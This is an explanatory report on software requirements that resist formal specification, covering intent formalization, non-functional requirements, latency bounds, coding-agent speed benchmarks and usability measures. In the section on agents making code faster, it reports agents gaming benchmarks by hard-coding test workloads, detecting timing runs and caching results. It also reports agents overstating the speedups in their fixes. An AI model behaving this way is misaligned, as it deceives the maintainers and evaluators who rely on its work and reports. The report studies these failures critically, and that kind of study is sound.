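# Software requirements that resist formal specification: usability, reasonableness and other unstated expectations

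## Intent, requirements and specifications

A software requirement states something a program should do or be. Customers, managers and users state most requirements in ordinary language. Programmers, and now coding agents, then turn these requirements into working programs. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code in a repository with little supervision. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, aims to make requirements precise enough that people can agree whether a program meets them. Many requirements are hard to state this precisely. People expect software to be easy to use, respond quickly, behave sensibly on unforeseen input, and have code that other programmers can read. They seldom write these expectations down in a form that a machine could test.

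In this report, *intent* is what a person wants from the software, whether or not they have said it or thought of it. A *requirement* states some part of that intent. A *formal specification* is a statement of required behavior precise enough for a machine to check. A *check* is any procedure a machine runs to decide whether software meets a requirement. The field uses these terms more loosely. Glinz (2024), in *Requirements Engineering Glossary*, gives "requirement" three senses: a need that somebody perceives, a property that a system shall have, and a document that records either. We use "intent" for the need and "requirement" for the statement so that we can ask how much of a person's intent the requirements capture.

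The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering, says that each requirement should be testable and have only one possible interpretation, and that the requirements as a whole should cover boundary conditions, exceptions and security needs. It also warns that many requirements are tacit and that users may leave important information unstated. Glinz defines completeness more modestly, as the degree to which a document contains all *known* relevant requirements, so a complete document can still omit requirements that nobody has thought of yet.

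### From tests to domain-specific languages

Formal specifications differ a good deal in strength. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) arranges them along a range, using the example of a small request to remove duplicates from a list of integers.

A request to remove duplicates from a list can be read in two ways. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes code that keeps one copy. If the user wanted both 2s removed, that code runs and looks right but returns the wrong list.

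The simplest formal specification is a test, such as one requiring the output [1, 3, 4] for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This test rules out the program that keeps one copy of each repeated number, but it checks only one input.

A code contract, or runtime assertion, is a condition written in the program's own language that the computer checks whenever the program runs. Lahiri's example is a postcondition, a condition on the result. The result must contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no others. The condition applies to any list, but it exposes an error only when the program runs on a list that triggers one.

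Logical contracts state these conditions in a language designed for proof, such as Dafny or Verus. A separate tool, the verifier, then tries to prove that the code satisfies them on every possible input before the code runs.

Domain-specific languages, which are notations for one narrow kind of program, are at the far end. A specification written in one is complete enough for a compiler to generate the code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a notation for binary message formats. A compiler turns the result into provably correct parsers (programs that read such messages). 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network protocol formats.

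Moving from tests to proofs makes a check cover more inputs, but does not bring the condition being checked closer to what the user wanted. Lahiri's postcondition settles which reading of "remove duplicates" applies, yet for the list above it accepts [4, 3, 1], which is in the wrong order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which has an added duplicate. Requiring the result to equal the list of numbers that occur only once in the input, in their original order, would fix this, and that specification is itself a one-line program for the task.

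*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example, in which the request is to sort a list but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a verifier will prove that it does, because it checks the code only against the specification and not against the original request. The paper's benchmark includes 182 Dafny examples in which the contract deliberately does not match the requirement, and all of them pass verification.

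### The case for formalizing intent

Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it because models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code is plausible enough that its errors are easy to miss. Lahiri proposes *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. A team need not prove its program correct. It may be enough for the user to approve or reject a few tests aimed at the points where different models' programs behave differently. As early evidence, Lahiri cites an experiment on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, in which postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. For Lahiri, the main obstacle is that only the user can tell whether a specification is correct.

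In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real issues from Python projects and gave the issues to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, scoring its work with hidden tests. The model resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided and about 95% when given a correct formal specification. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the model with the specification still scored 6.9 percentage points higher than an agent given only that hint. When the model had to write its own specification first, it gained nothing. A panel of language-model auditors passed only 56% of the specifications it wrote. The most common fault, found on 42.5% of tasks, was that the specification constrained only some of the required behavior.

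This supports Lahiri's claims that a correct specification is very valuable and that getting one is the hard part. The 95% needs a caveat, though, because Ma and colleagues' pipeline had access to the known fix and the hidden tests when it wrote the correct specifications, and nobody has those when the work begins.

A different limit concerns what intent formalization takes in at all. Lahiri lists seven open problems:

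- moving from benchmark exercises to real systems with side effects and concurrency
- capturing the intent behind a change to existing code
- deciding what is worth clarifying with the user
- measuring the quality of specifications automatically
- handling richer logics
- designing the interaction between people and AI over specifications
- fitting all this into developers' workflows

These mostly concern what programs do, and they leave out usability, readability and speed. The item on interaction is about tools for writing specifications, not the resulting software. Speed comes up only indirectly, when "add caching" is given as an example of a change request. The omission matters even in the toy example. A program that counts each number's occurrences by rescanning the whole list satisfies the postcondition on every input, but it makes a trillion comparisons on a list of a million numbers.

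Ma and colleagues reached the same limit when they extended their method to 266 larger Python tasks. They could not build a usable formal specification for 22 of them, because the accepted change did not alter any behavior that conditions on inputs and outputs can capture. Most of those changes only renamed or moved code, which somebody evidently wanted done.

### A CSV export

Take an ordinary request to the developers of an online shop: "add a CSV export of a customer's orders". CSV, for comma-separated values, is a plain text format in which each record takes a row and commas separate the fields; spreadsheet programs can open it. Some properties of the export are easy to check:

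1. The file contains a header row and exactly one further row for each of the customer's orders.
2. Reading the file back with a standard CSV parser gives the same order numbers, dates and totals as the shop's database.
3. No row belongs to another customer.

A programmer can write each of these as a short test and run it on thousands of made-up customers. The person who asked for the export also expects a good deal more:

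- The file opens in the customer's spreadsheet program with accented names intact and the leading zeros still on the order numbers.
- A customer with 50,000 orders does not wait ten minutes, and the export does not slow the shop down for everyone else.
- People find the export button without help and understand the column headings.
- The new code uses the date formatting and permission checks that the project already has, and the next programmer can follow it.
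- Something sensible happens for a customer with no orders, for an order with a partial refund, and for an order note that starts with an equals sign, which a spreadsheet program may treat as a formula.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestJack* that people routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer, much as customers never mention the features they take for granted. This is not careless, and it is harmless as long as writer and reader share the same background. In one of their examples, a programming task asked for an option to send CSV output to a file, where the user types the format, a colon and then the file's path. The reference solution handles paths that contain a colon. The request did not mention such paths, the official tests did not try one, and many agents' programs failed on them.

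Yao and colleagues use the models' own behavior to decide whether a program that omits an unstated requirement is wrong. If most models implement the requirement, they take this as evidence that a reader can infer it and count the omission as the program's fault, but if more than half omit it, they attribute the omission to the request. The rule is workable but rough, as they acknowledge, because agents may understand a requirement and still skip it when tests give no credit for it. Even after excusing omissions attributed to the request, they found that 34.4% of the 4,487 agent solutions that had passed their benchmarks' tests violated a requirement of the task.

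### Ambiguity, vagueness and incompleteness

Three defects in the wording of requirements are easily confused. A requirement is *ambiguous* when it has more than one distinct meaning. "Customer" in the CSV request might mean the person who logs in or the company whose account six people use to place orders. A requirement is *incomplete* when it lacks information the programmer needs. The CSV request, for example, doesn't specify date formats or which columns to include. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) defines a *vague* term as one that has borderline cases. If the requester adds that the export should be "quick", one second qualifies and ten minutes does not, but there may be no right answer for fifteen seconds.

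The literature does not consistently distinguish vagueness, ambiguity and incompleteness. Nair and Anish describe a taxonomy that treats both vagueness and incompleteness as kinds of ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) applies "vagueness" to missing detail. Its example is a request for "the product of the digits" of a number, which leaves open which digits to include. For 3526, one program multiplies all the digits and returns 180, while another multiplies only the odd ones and returns 15. Under the definitions above, that request is incomplete, or perhaps ambiguous, but not vague, because it involves no borderline cases.

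The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ambiguity calls for a choice between readings and incompleteness for another sentence, while vagueness calls for a line that somebody has to draw. Writing requirements in the form of test cases deals with ambiguity, according to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, but does not in itself solve incompleteness. (Even careful wording leaves a residue that philosophers call open texture: a well-defined term can still meet a new case that its definition does not settle.)

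*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how ambiguity and incompleteness affect agents, using versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three areas. When constraints, such as rules on which files an agent may open, were unclear or absent, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The drop in compliance is hardly a measure of carelessness, because agents were scored against rules that the request had stated unclearly or left out. But the small drop in completion means that a finished job is poor evidence that the request contained everything that mattered.

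### Why an expectation is missing

Better wording helps with only some of the expectations behind the CSV export. An expectation can be missing from a specification for three different reasons.

Often *nobody wrote the requirement down, though they could have*. The leading zeros on order numbers are an example, since one test would cover them. Readers can fill such gaps some of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with older models on tasks such as travel advice and explaining code. The models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that the instructions left out, but only 22.9% of those that apply under particular conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Writing more requirements down made the models follow each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. The percentages will have changed with newer models, but the finding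 that conditional requirements are the easiest to miss seems more likely to last, because a writer has to imagine the condition before stating the rule.

For other expectations, *only a stand-in can be measured*. The shop wants customers to find the export button and understand what it does. A machine can count the clicks between the home page and the button, and a researcher can time ten volunteers looking for it. Each number is a proxy measure, which stands in for the property people care about but can improve when that property doesn't. For example, a developer could cut the path from four clicks to one but give the button a label that nobody understands.

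And sometimes *nobody has decided what would satisfy the expectation*. For the order with a partial refund, the export could show the original total, the amount after the refund, or both, and an accountant may want something different from what the customer wants. The requester has quite possibly never considered it. Lahiri's point that only the user can judge a specification needs a qualification here, because the user has no answer until they decide on one.

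A single expectation can be missing for more than one of these reasons. "Quick" is partly undecided, and once somebody has chosen a limit in seconds, that limit may still be a poor proxy for whether customers mind the wait. Identifying which reasons apply to each expectation matters because a remedy for one does little for another. More tests repair an omission. More tests of a proxy pin down the number without bringing it closer to the real property. When the question is undecided, whoever writes the test, whether a person or an agent, settles it by accident through their own assumptions.

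## Non-functional requirements and performance

A *non-functional requirement* concerns how well or in what manner software works, rather than what it computes. For example, a shop owner who asks for a "quick" export wants the same file sooner. Speed, security, usability and maintainability are the usual examples, and most of the expectations missing from Lahiri's list of open problems are non-functional requirements.

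### A disputed definition

Requirements engineers often use the term "non-functional requirement" but have never agreed on what it means. *On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) compares definitions from textbooks, standards, a doctoral thesis and Wikipedia, and finds that they differ in substance as well as wording. Some apply the term only to the system as a whole, while others allow a non-functional requirement on a single function. One textbook includes restrictions on the development process, which most definitions exclude. Another definition rules out observable behavior, yet the thesis defines non-functional requirements as "behavioral properties". Glinz suspects that the thesis's wording was a mistake, but points out that nobody caught it.

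Another problem is that rewriting a requirement can change its category. In Glinz's example, a customer database must "prevent any unauthorized access". This requirement is non-functional on all the definitions in the survey, and so is a version that keeps the probability of unauthorized access below one in 100,000. But if an analyst refines the requirement to say that the database admits only authorized users who give their user name and password, it describes a function, which a programmer can test like any other.

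"Fast" can be refined in the same way. "The export should be fast" might become "every night the shop writes each customer's orders to a file, and the export button delivers the stored file", which a test can check exactly. But neither refinement is equivalent to the requirement it replaced. A thief with a stolen password satisfies the login rule, and the stored file may download slowly or lack this morning's order. Each requirement became easy to check because the analyst chose one means of achieving it, and the check now covers only that means.

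Glinz therefore classifies a requirement by the concern that prompted it. A requirement is functional if the concern is behavior or data, and a performance requirement if the concern is timing, speed, volume or throughput. If the concern is a quality such as reliability or usability, it is a "specific quality" requirement. Any other restriction on the solution is a constraint. Everything except the functional requirements counts as non-functional. Under this scheme, the password rule is still a security requirement, because security is the reason for it.

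How a team can verify a requirement depends on its form. Testers can test a described operation or prove it correct, and they can measure a quantity. According to Glinz, a purely qualitative requirement can only be verified indirectly, such as through users' judgment, a prototype or a derived metric.

In *An Ontological Interpretation of Non-Functional Requirements* (2014), Guizzardi, Li and colleagues still called the nature of these requirements an open question. They proposed treating the requirements as qualities, in the philosophical sense of properties that a thing has.

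### The ISO/IEC 25010 list

Many teams work from a list of non-functional requirements instead of defining the term. The best-known list is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition names nine characteristics of a software product.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example from the CSV export |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Complete, correct and appropriate functions | Every order appears with the right total |
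| Performance efficiency | Response time, use of resources, capacity | The wait for 50,000 orders |
| Compatibility | Sharing data and an environment with other products | The file opens in common spreadsheet programs |
| Interaction capability ("usability" in the 2011 edition) | How easily people learn and operate the product | Customers find the button |
| Reliability | Absence of faults, availability, recovery | A dropped connection does not leave half a file that looks whole |
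| Security | Confidentiality, integrity, resistance to attack | No customer can download another's orders |
| Maintainability | How easily programmers can analyze, change and test the code | Adding a column takes an hour and not a week |
| Flexibility ("portability" in the 2011 edition) | Adapting to new environments and larger loads | The export survives a change of database |
| Safety | Avoiding danger to people, property and the environment | Hardly applies |

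Functional suitability heads the list, so the standard does not separate functional from non-functional requirements as Glinz and others tried to do. In practice, the list is useful as a reminder. A team that goes through the nine rows will probably ask what happens when the connection drops, which the original request did not mention. However, the standard sets no levels, so a team that has written "performance efficiency" beside the export still has to decide how long the export may take.

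### Softgoals

In 1992 John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed a way to work with such requirements without first making them exact. They treated each one as a *softgoal*, a goal with no clear-cut test of satisfaction. A design can help or hurt a softgoal, and it can *satisfice* one, meaning meet it well enough. They borrowed "satisfice" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for people who settle for an adequate option instead of searching for the best.

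The designer draws a graph. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter from the book that grew out of this work, has an example for a system that manages credit card accounts. The two softgoals at the top are secure accounts and good performance for accounts. The designer splits security into integrity, confidentiality and availability, and integrity into completeness and accuracy. Performance splits into response time and economical use of space. These are AND links, which means the parent needs all of its parts. The designer can also mark a softgoal as a priority, as accuracy is here.

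Design options sit below the softgoals and connect to them through contribution links. An option can *make* a softgoal (satisfice it on its own), *help* it, *hurt* it or *break* it. The following table shows a small graph for the CSV export. The top softgoal, "a good export", has an AND link to the three softgoals in the column headings.

| Design option | Quick for the customer | Light on the shop's servers | Up to date |
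|---|---|---|---|
| Build the file while the customer waits | hurts | hurts | makes |
| Build everybody's file each night | makes | helps | hurts |
| Put the request in a queue and email a link | hurts | helps | helps |

To evaluate an option, the designer marks it as chosen and follows its links upward. Building files each night satisfices "quick", gives some support to "light on the servers" and counts against "up to date". The parent, "a good export", needs all three, so the weakness on "up to date" affects it too. The designer must then judge the result, and may decide that day-old data is good enough for this shop, or that accountants need today's orders and the queue is better. The chapter calls the evaluation "semi-automatic" because it needs this judgment. No option in the table does well on everything, and the graph is mainly useful for recording which softgoal was sacrificed and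 why.

People can use the graph to argue about a design before any code exists, but it doesn't provide a test that a machine could run on the finished program. A "hurts" link doesn't record how much harm is done, so it would be the same whether the customer waited two seconds or ten minutes for the file to be built on request. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* keeps the structure of this qualitative method and adds a lightweight way to score the options numerically.

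### The case for a number

The other classic response is to attach a measurement from the start. In Volere, a requirements template by Suzanne and James Robertson, each requirement carries a *fit criterion*, a measurable condition that tells whether a solution meets it. Tom Gilb's planning language, Planguage, asks for several levels instead of one. An entry for the export might read:

- *Scale:* seconds from the click until the file is complete
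- *Meter:* a one-hour load test before each release
- *Past:* 40 seconds
- *Fail:* 10 seconds
- *Goal:* 3 seconds
- *Stretch:* 1 second

Unlike a single fit criterion, the separate levels distinguish 4 seconds, which is disappointing, from 11 seconds, which is a reason not to release.

Gilb holds that a team can quantify any quality it cares about. Someone who wants more maintainable code must be able to tell, at least sometimes, that one version is more maintainable than another, and whatever they judge by can serve as a scale. If they judge by how long a newcomer takes to fix a bug, the team can plant a bug and measure how many hours each of five newcomers takes to fix it. If they can't name any difference that better maintainability would make, it is unclear what they are asking for.

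Even a rough number is worth having. Without one, the programmer guesses how much effort to spend on maintainability, and nobody learns until much later that the customer had a different amount in mind. In their management book *Peopleware*, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister use the name "Gilb's law" for the claim that anything you need to quantify can be measured in some way that is better than not measuring it at all. Quantifying requirements also reveals conflicts between them. In *Quantifying Non-Functional Requirements*, Hill and Wang resolved such conflicts as they refined the qualitative requirements for a secure internet telephone service into quantities.

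This is a good reason to write fit criteria, but the scale is still a proxy. A newcomer might fix the planted bug in an hour in code that is almost impossible to extend. The hours may well track maintainability as long as nobody is trying to reduce them. Once a contract or an agent's score depends on the hours, somebody has a reason to reduce them with the least effort, which may leave the code no easier to maintain. Measuring can then be worse than not measuring if the team stops reading the code because it has a figure to rely on.

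This objection is weaker for speed, because the number of seconds is very close to what the customer cares about. Glinz adds that people broadly agree to measure performance in time, volume and volume per unit of time, while for every other quality the people involved first have to agree on a measure.

### From "fast" to a latency bound

"An export takes at most 3 seconds" looks precise, but it is hard to use as a requirement. It omits the size of the export and how busy the shop is, and a single slow run in a million violates it. A workable version states a load and allows some exceptions:

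> At least 95% of exports finish within 3 seconds of the click, measured over one hour with 50 export requests a minute. The requests come from customers drawn at random from those who exported last November, and the test runs on servers like the live ones.

The test produces 50 × 60 = 3,000 waiting times. At least 95% of them must be 3 seconds or less, so up to 150 exports may take longer. Engineers call this a bound on the 95th percentile of latency, the shortest time within which at least 95% of the exports finish.

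A percentile bound can miss serious delays if the percentile is too low. Suppose 2,900 exports take 1 second and the other 100 take a minute. The average is (2,900 + 6,000) / 3,000, or just under 3 seconds, so the exports meet a bound on the average. The 95th percentile is 1 second, so they also meet the bound above. But the 100 slow exports may well belong to the customers with 50,000 orders, whose long waits prompted the requirement. Adding "and at least 99% finish within 10 seconds" catches the problem, because it allows only 30 exports to take longer than that.

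Chance also affects the result. If a program finishes 95% of exports in time over the long run, a test of only 100 exports could easily show 91 or 99 finishing in time, so the same code might pass one day and fail the next. With 3,000 exports, the usual spread shrinks to less than one percentage point either way. This assumes that slow exports don't delay others, but in a real shop they sometimes will.

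Projects sometimes write a performance requirement as a crude time limit in a test. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) that the coding agent Devin opened at Cal.com, a scheduling service. A function that computes free appointment slots was taking about 6 seconds with hundreds of date ranges. Devin reported reducing this to about 70 milliseconds and added a test requiring the function to handle up to 2,000 date ranges in under 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested 1 second instead, and another approved the change. The project merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it, and nobody had reported repeating the measurement. If the function takes 70 milliseconds on the test's workload, it could become fourteen times slower and still pass a 1-second limit. That margin is sensible because timings vary on test machines, but it means the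 test mainly catches a return to the old slowness.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound on the export is a formal specification that a machine can check. Several questions about "fast" remain, and they can't be resolved by making the bound more precise.

Somebody has to choose the workload for a performance test. Last November's customers are a reasonable guess, but the shop may since have signed up wholesalers with order histories a hundred times longer, which the old traffic would not include. Testing with only wholesalers would push the programmer to optimize for a case that most customers never encounter.

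The bound also does not limit what the programmer may give up for speed. A program could meet it by using so much of the database's capacity that the checkout page becomes very slow, or by serving yesterday's file. The owner can add bounds on the checkout page's response time and the age of the data, but each one rules out only a bad tradeoff that somebody thought of.

The specification also allows any behavior above 50 requests a minute. It has the form "if the load is at most 50, then the export is quick", and in logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so a crash at 51 requests a minute satisfies it. The owner presumably expects the export to slow down gradually or ask people to come back later, and would be annoyed if it crashed.

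Jon Whittle, Pete Sawyer and colleagues introduced the RELAX language in 2009 for self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration while running to handle conditions their designers could not list. An analyst can keep a firm "shall" for requirements that must always hold and loosen others with phrases such as AS MANY AS POSSIBLE or AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE. For each loosened requirement, the analyst also records which features of the environment cause the uncertainty, what the system can monitor to detect them, and which other requirements depend on it.

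The phrases get their meaning from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, the analyst supplies a curve that is 1 for no delay and falls steadily as the delay grows. With the curve m(t) = 1 − t/60, where t is in seconds and m stays at 0 after a minute, an export that takes 3 seconds satisfies the requirement to degree 0.95 and one that takes 30 seconds to degree 0.5. The requirement still applies at 51 requests a minute. These degrees give the system a basis for choosing a slow export over none, and for weighing the loss in satisfaction against the checkout.

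Such a curve suits a vague word like "quick" better than a sharp limit does, since a wait of 3.1 seconds is hardly worse than one of 3. But somebody has to draw the curve, and it's hard to see why half a minute should score 0.5 rather than 0.6. The score also depends only on how early the export arrives, not on what was possible, so a wait of 40 seconds scores the same whether the programmer could easily have cut it to 5 or had tried everything.

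### Agents asked to make code faster

Benchmarks for coding agents, like the latency bound, use a workload, a clock and tests. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues present the performance test as the "precise specification" of each of their 102 tasks and contrast it with the ambiguity of ordinary issue reports.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collects 498 real speed improvements from nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. For each one, an agent gets the code from before the improvement and a slow script, and must make the script run faster while the library's existing tests still pass. The score on a task is the *speedup ratio*, the agent's speedup divided by the human expert's. If the expert made the script 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24.

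The highest-scoring agent in the paper, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, beat the expert on 43% of the tasks, so its overall score of 0.225 doesn't mean it had less than a quarter of the expert's ability. An agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more tasks (52%) but scored only 0.148.

This is because the benchmark combines tasks using the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/SR, where SR is each task's speedup ratio, with a minimum of 0.001. A task on which the agent equals the expert adds 1 to that sum, and a task at the minimum adds 1,000. An agent that equalled the expert on 497 tasks and hit the minimum on one would score 498 / 1,497, or about 0.33. On one task, the expert's change made the script about 249,000 times faster, so an agent would hit the minimum just by leaving the script unchanged.

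In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the final score for the eight agents they compared. When they raised the lowest allowed ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.155 to 0.952 on the same patches. Its median ratio was 1.006. An agent can therefore score at about a sixth of expert level or roughly equal to an expert, depending on the formula. Neither formula is wrong, since maintainers differ in which results matter to them. A maintainer who merges patches without reading them should worry about the worst ten, while one who reviews everything will care more about the typical patch.

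The comparison with an expert is also less reliable than it looks. Chen and colleagues re-ran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of Google cloud machine. On every run, 411 of 498 SWE-fficiency patches still met the rule that had admitted their task to the benchmark, as did 39 of 102 for GSO and 11 of 140 for a third benchmark, SWE-Perf. SWE-Perf measures speed with unit tests that programmers mostly wrote to check correctness, and its median expert patch changed the running time by 0.03%. A specification based on those tests is exact, but it has very little to do with what people want when they ask for faster software.

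Agents have improved quickly on these tasks. GSO counts a success when a patch passes the tests and achieves at least 95% of the human speedup. In its original evaluation, no agent succeeded on more than 5% of tasks, but the Stanford AIMS Lab has since reported 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40% for GPT-5.5. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed MiniMax M3 at 0.348 on SWE-fficiency in June 2026. Chen and colleagues examined ten public submissions on the 450 SWE-fficiency and GSO tasks that had remained valid on every machine. For 384 of those tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the expert.

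Some of the gains are not real, however. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues found patches that hard-coded features of the test workload, such as the expected shape of the data. One patch made a pandas function for processing groups of rows return its input unchanged. Other agents tried to detect when the benchmark was timing them, or to save results from one timing run for the next, and the researchers had to add defenses. GSO's leaderboard now has a separate column that penalizes such tricks, and *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) concludes that raw speedup is unsafe as a score for the same reason. Running time is about as good a measure of software quality as there is, and agents still found ways to reduce it without making the software faster outside the benchmark.

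Unlike the benchmarks, projects that receive agents' work usually do not measure the performance of every patch. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed in 582 public repositories, and only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes on which they reached a decision. Acceptance depended more on the agent's history in the repository than on the coded content of the fix or the evidence supplied with it.

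The researchers then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small, and the researchers chose only fixes that also changed a test, so the proportions may not hold for agents' fixes in general. The fourteen are still troubling, because a maintainer who asks for faster code assumes the results will stay the same.

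### Does a fuller description help?

One-line requests such as "make it efficient" leave much open, and a natural remedy is to spell them out in the terms of the ISO standard. Pereira and Garcia (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The requirements covered performance, error handling, readability and "code smell", a term for signs of poor design. The model received each requirement as a single line, as a paragraph based on ISO/IEC 25010:2023, or as the same ISO content in JSON, a structured data format. The ISO versions added explicit constraints and acceptance criteria, such as a limit on how deeply the code may nest. Each version came in ten wordings.

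The fuller descriptions did not make the programs more correct. For performance, readability and code smell, the share of problems solved moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. For error handling, the pass rate on an extended set of tests fell from 81.0% with the single line to 76.0% with the paragraph and 78.4% with JSON. The code generated from the fuller error-handling descriptions contained more statements for raising and catching errors. HumanEval's tests check for exact outputs, so a function that rejects a doubtful input may fail a test that requires an answer. Pereira and Garcia do not say whether this is better defensive design or a loss of correctness, because the tests cannot distinguish the two.

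The ISO paragraph improved style, which the researchers measured by counting the warnings about coding conventions that Pylint, a program that inspects Python code, gave per ten lines. In the performance condition, the count fell from 0.88 with the single line to 0.69 with the ISO paragraph, and it fell for the other requirements too. Much of the improvement came from the single line, since the count was 1.85 without any quality request. Whether the ISO content came as prose or JSON made almost no difference.

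Programs written to the detailed performance requirement averaged 0.08 seconds, against 0.04 for those written to the single-line version. This difference may not be real, because the researchers collected the single-line results a month or more before the others. The gap is also suspiciously uniform, with nearly every time in one batch higher than every time in the other. For error handling, the gap is just as uniform but in the opposite direction. A change in the test machine could produce this pattern more easily than a change in the code. Pereira and Garcia treat the times as indicative only, and the experiment leaves open whether a detailed performance requirement yields faster programs.

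HumanEval problems are also too small to show much about maintainability. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) uses changes to real projects instead. Its 188 tasks come from pull requests in which developers improved documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style or program logic without changing what the code did. It scores the results with 92 automated rules. Some prohibit a practice, such as catching every error indiscriminately, and others set limits, such as at most three levels of nesting. The benchmark does not cover speed or security.

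The agents' main difficulty was preserving the program's behavior. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed the behavior checks on 70.0% of its valid outputs. When agents passed, they scored close to the human developers and sometimes higher. Program logic was the only category where every agent trailed the humans, with average gains of 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points against 1.5. Codex came closest. The category has 14 rules, so its 0.2-point gap means the humans satisfied about one more rule in every 36 tasks.

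There is more reason to doubt the rules than the agents' scores. To find their tasks, Xue and colleagues collected 226,955 records, each pairing a merged pull request with one Python file it changed, and used keywords to favor non-functional improvements. They then scored each file before and after the change. The score rose for 6,775 records, fell for 7,566 and stayed the same for 211,914. Keyword filtering is imprecise, and many of those changes surely had other purposes. But the benchmark kept only records whose score rose, so it leaves out any improvement that a maintainer merged but the 92 rules did not detect.

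## Usability and readability

Usability and readability depend partly on who uses the software and who reads its code, so a check that examines only the software can't fully determine either one. A heading that a bookkeeper understands at once may puzzle a customer who has never seen an invoice, and an idiom that an experienced Python programmer understands at a glance can stop a beginner for ten minutes.

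### Specified users, goals and context

ISO 9241-11 (2018), part of the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a system, product or service, in a specified context of use, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Usability therefore depends on the users, their goals and the context. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort and money they spend relative to the results they get. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

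The word "specified" occurs three times because a claim of usability means little until somebody has filled in all three blanks.

The users of the CSV export might be accountants who run it every month or customers who run it only once. An abbreviated column heading saves the accountants space, but other users won't understand it.

The *goals* are outcomes. ISO distinguishes them from tasks, which are particular ways of reaching them. For example, someone might click the export button, which is a task, with the goal of getting last year's purchases into a tax return. They can complete the task and still miss the goal, for instance if the file gives totals without sales tax.

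The *context of use* covers people's resources and their technical, physical, social and organizational surroundings. For example, spreadsheet programs set up for German usually expect semicolons between fields, so a comma-separated file that opens correctly in London may open in Berlin with each row in a single cell.

So an unchanged program can become less usable when the shop starts selling to Germany. A note in the standard states that usability "is not an attribute of a product", although suitable attributes contribute to it. On that view, "interaction capability", the newer name in ISO/IEC 25010, suits a product better than "usability" did.

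With the three blanks filled in, "the export should be easy to use" can get a fit criterion:

> At least 90% of customers who have ordered before but never exported can open last year's orders in their own spreadsheet program within two minutes, without help.

### Success, time and a questionnaire

Researchers commonly use one measure for each part of the definition. *Task success*, the share of people who finish, measures effectiveness. *Time on task* measures efficiency, and a questionnaire measures satisfaction.

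Task success is simple to calculate, but measuring it precisely takes many people. If 8 of 10 volunteers manage the export, the success rate among all such customers could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, a range too wide to show whether the shop meets its 90% criterion. If 80 of 100 manage it, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, and the shop has clearly failed. The latency test for the same export produced 3,000 measurements in an hour at almost no cost, but each measurement of task success needs a different person who has not seen the page before.

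Time on task can be misleading on its own. Suppose eight people finish a task in 20 seconds and two finish in 120, for an average of 40 seconds. A redesign then confuses the two slower people so badly that they give up. The average among those who finish falls to 20 seconds, even though the page has become worse. Reporting the success rate alongside the time would show the problem, since it falls from 100% to 80%.

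The best-known questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, or SUS, which John Brooke devised in 1986. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable and contribute the answer minus 1. The even-numbered ones are unfavorable and contribute 5 minus the answer. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score between 0 and 100. One customer's answers about the export might look like this:

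| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use this frequently | 1 | 0 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
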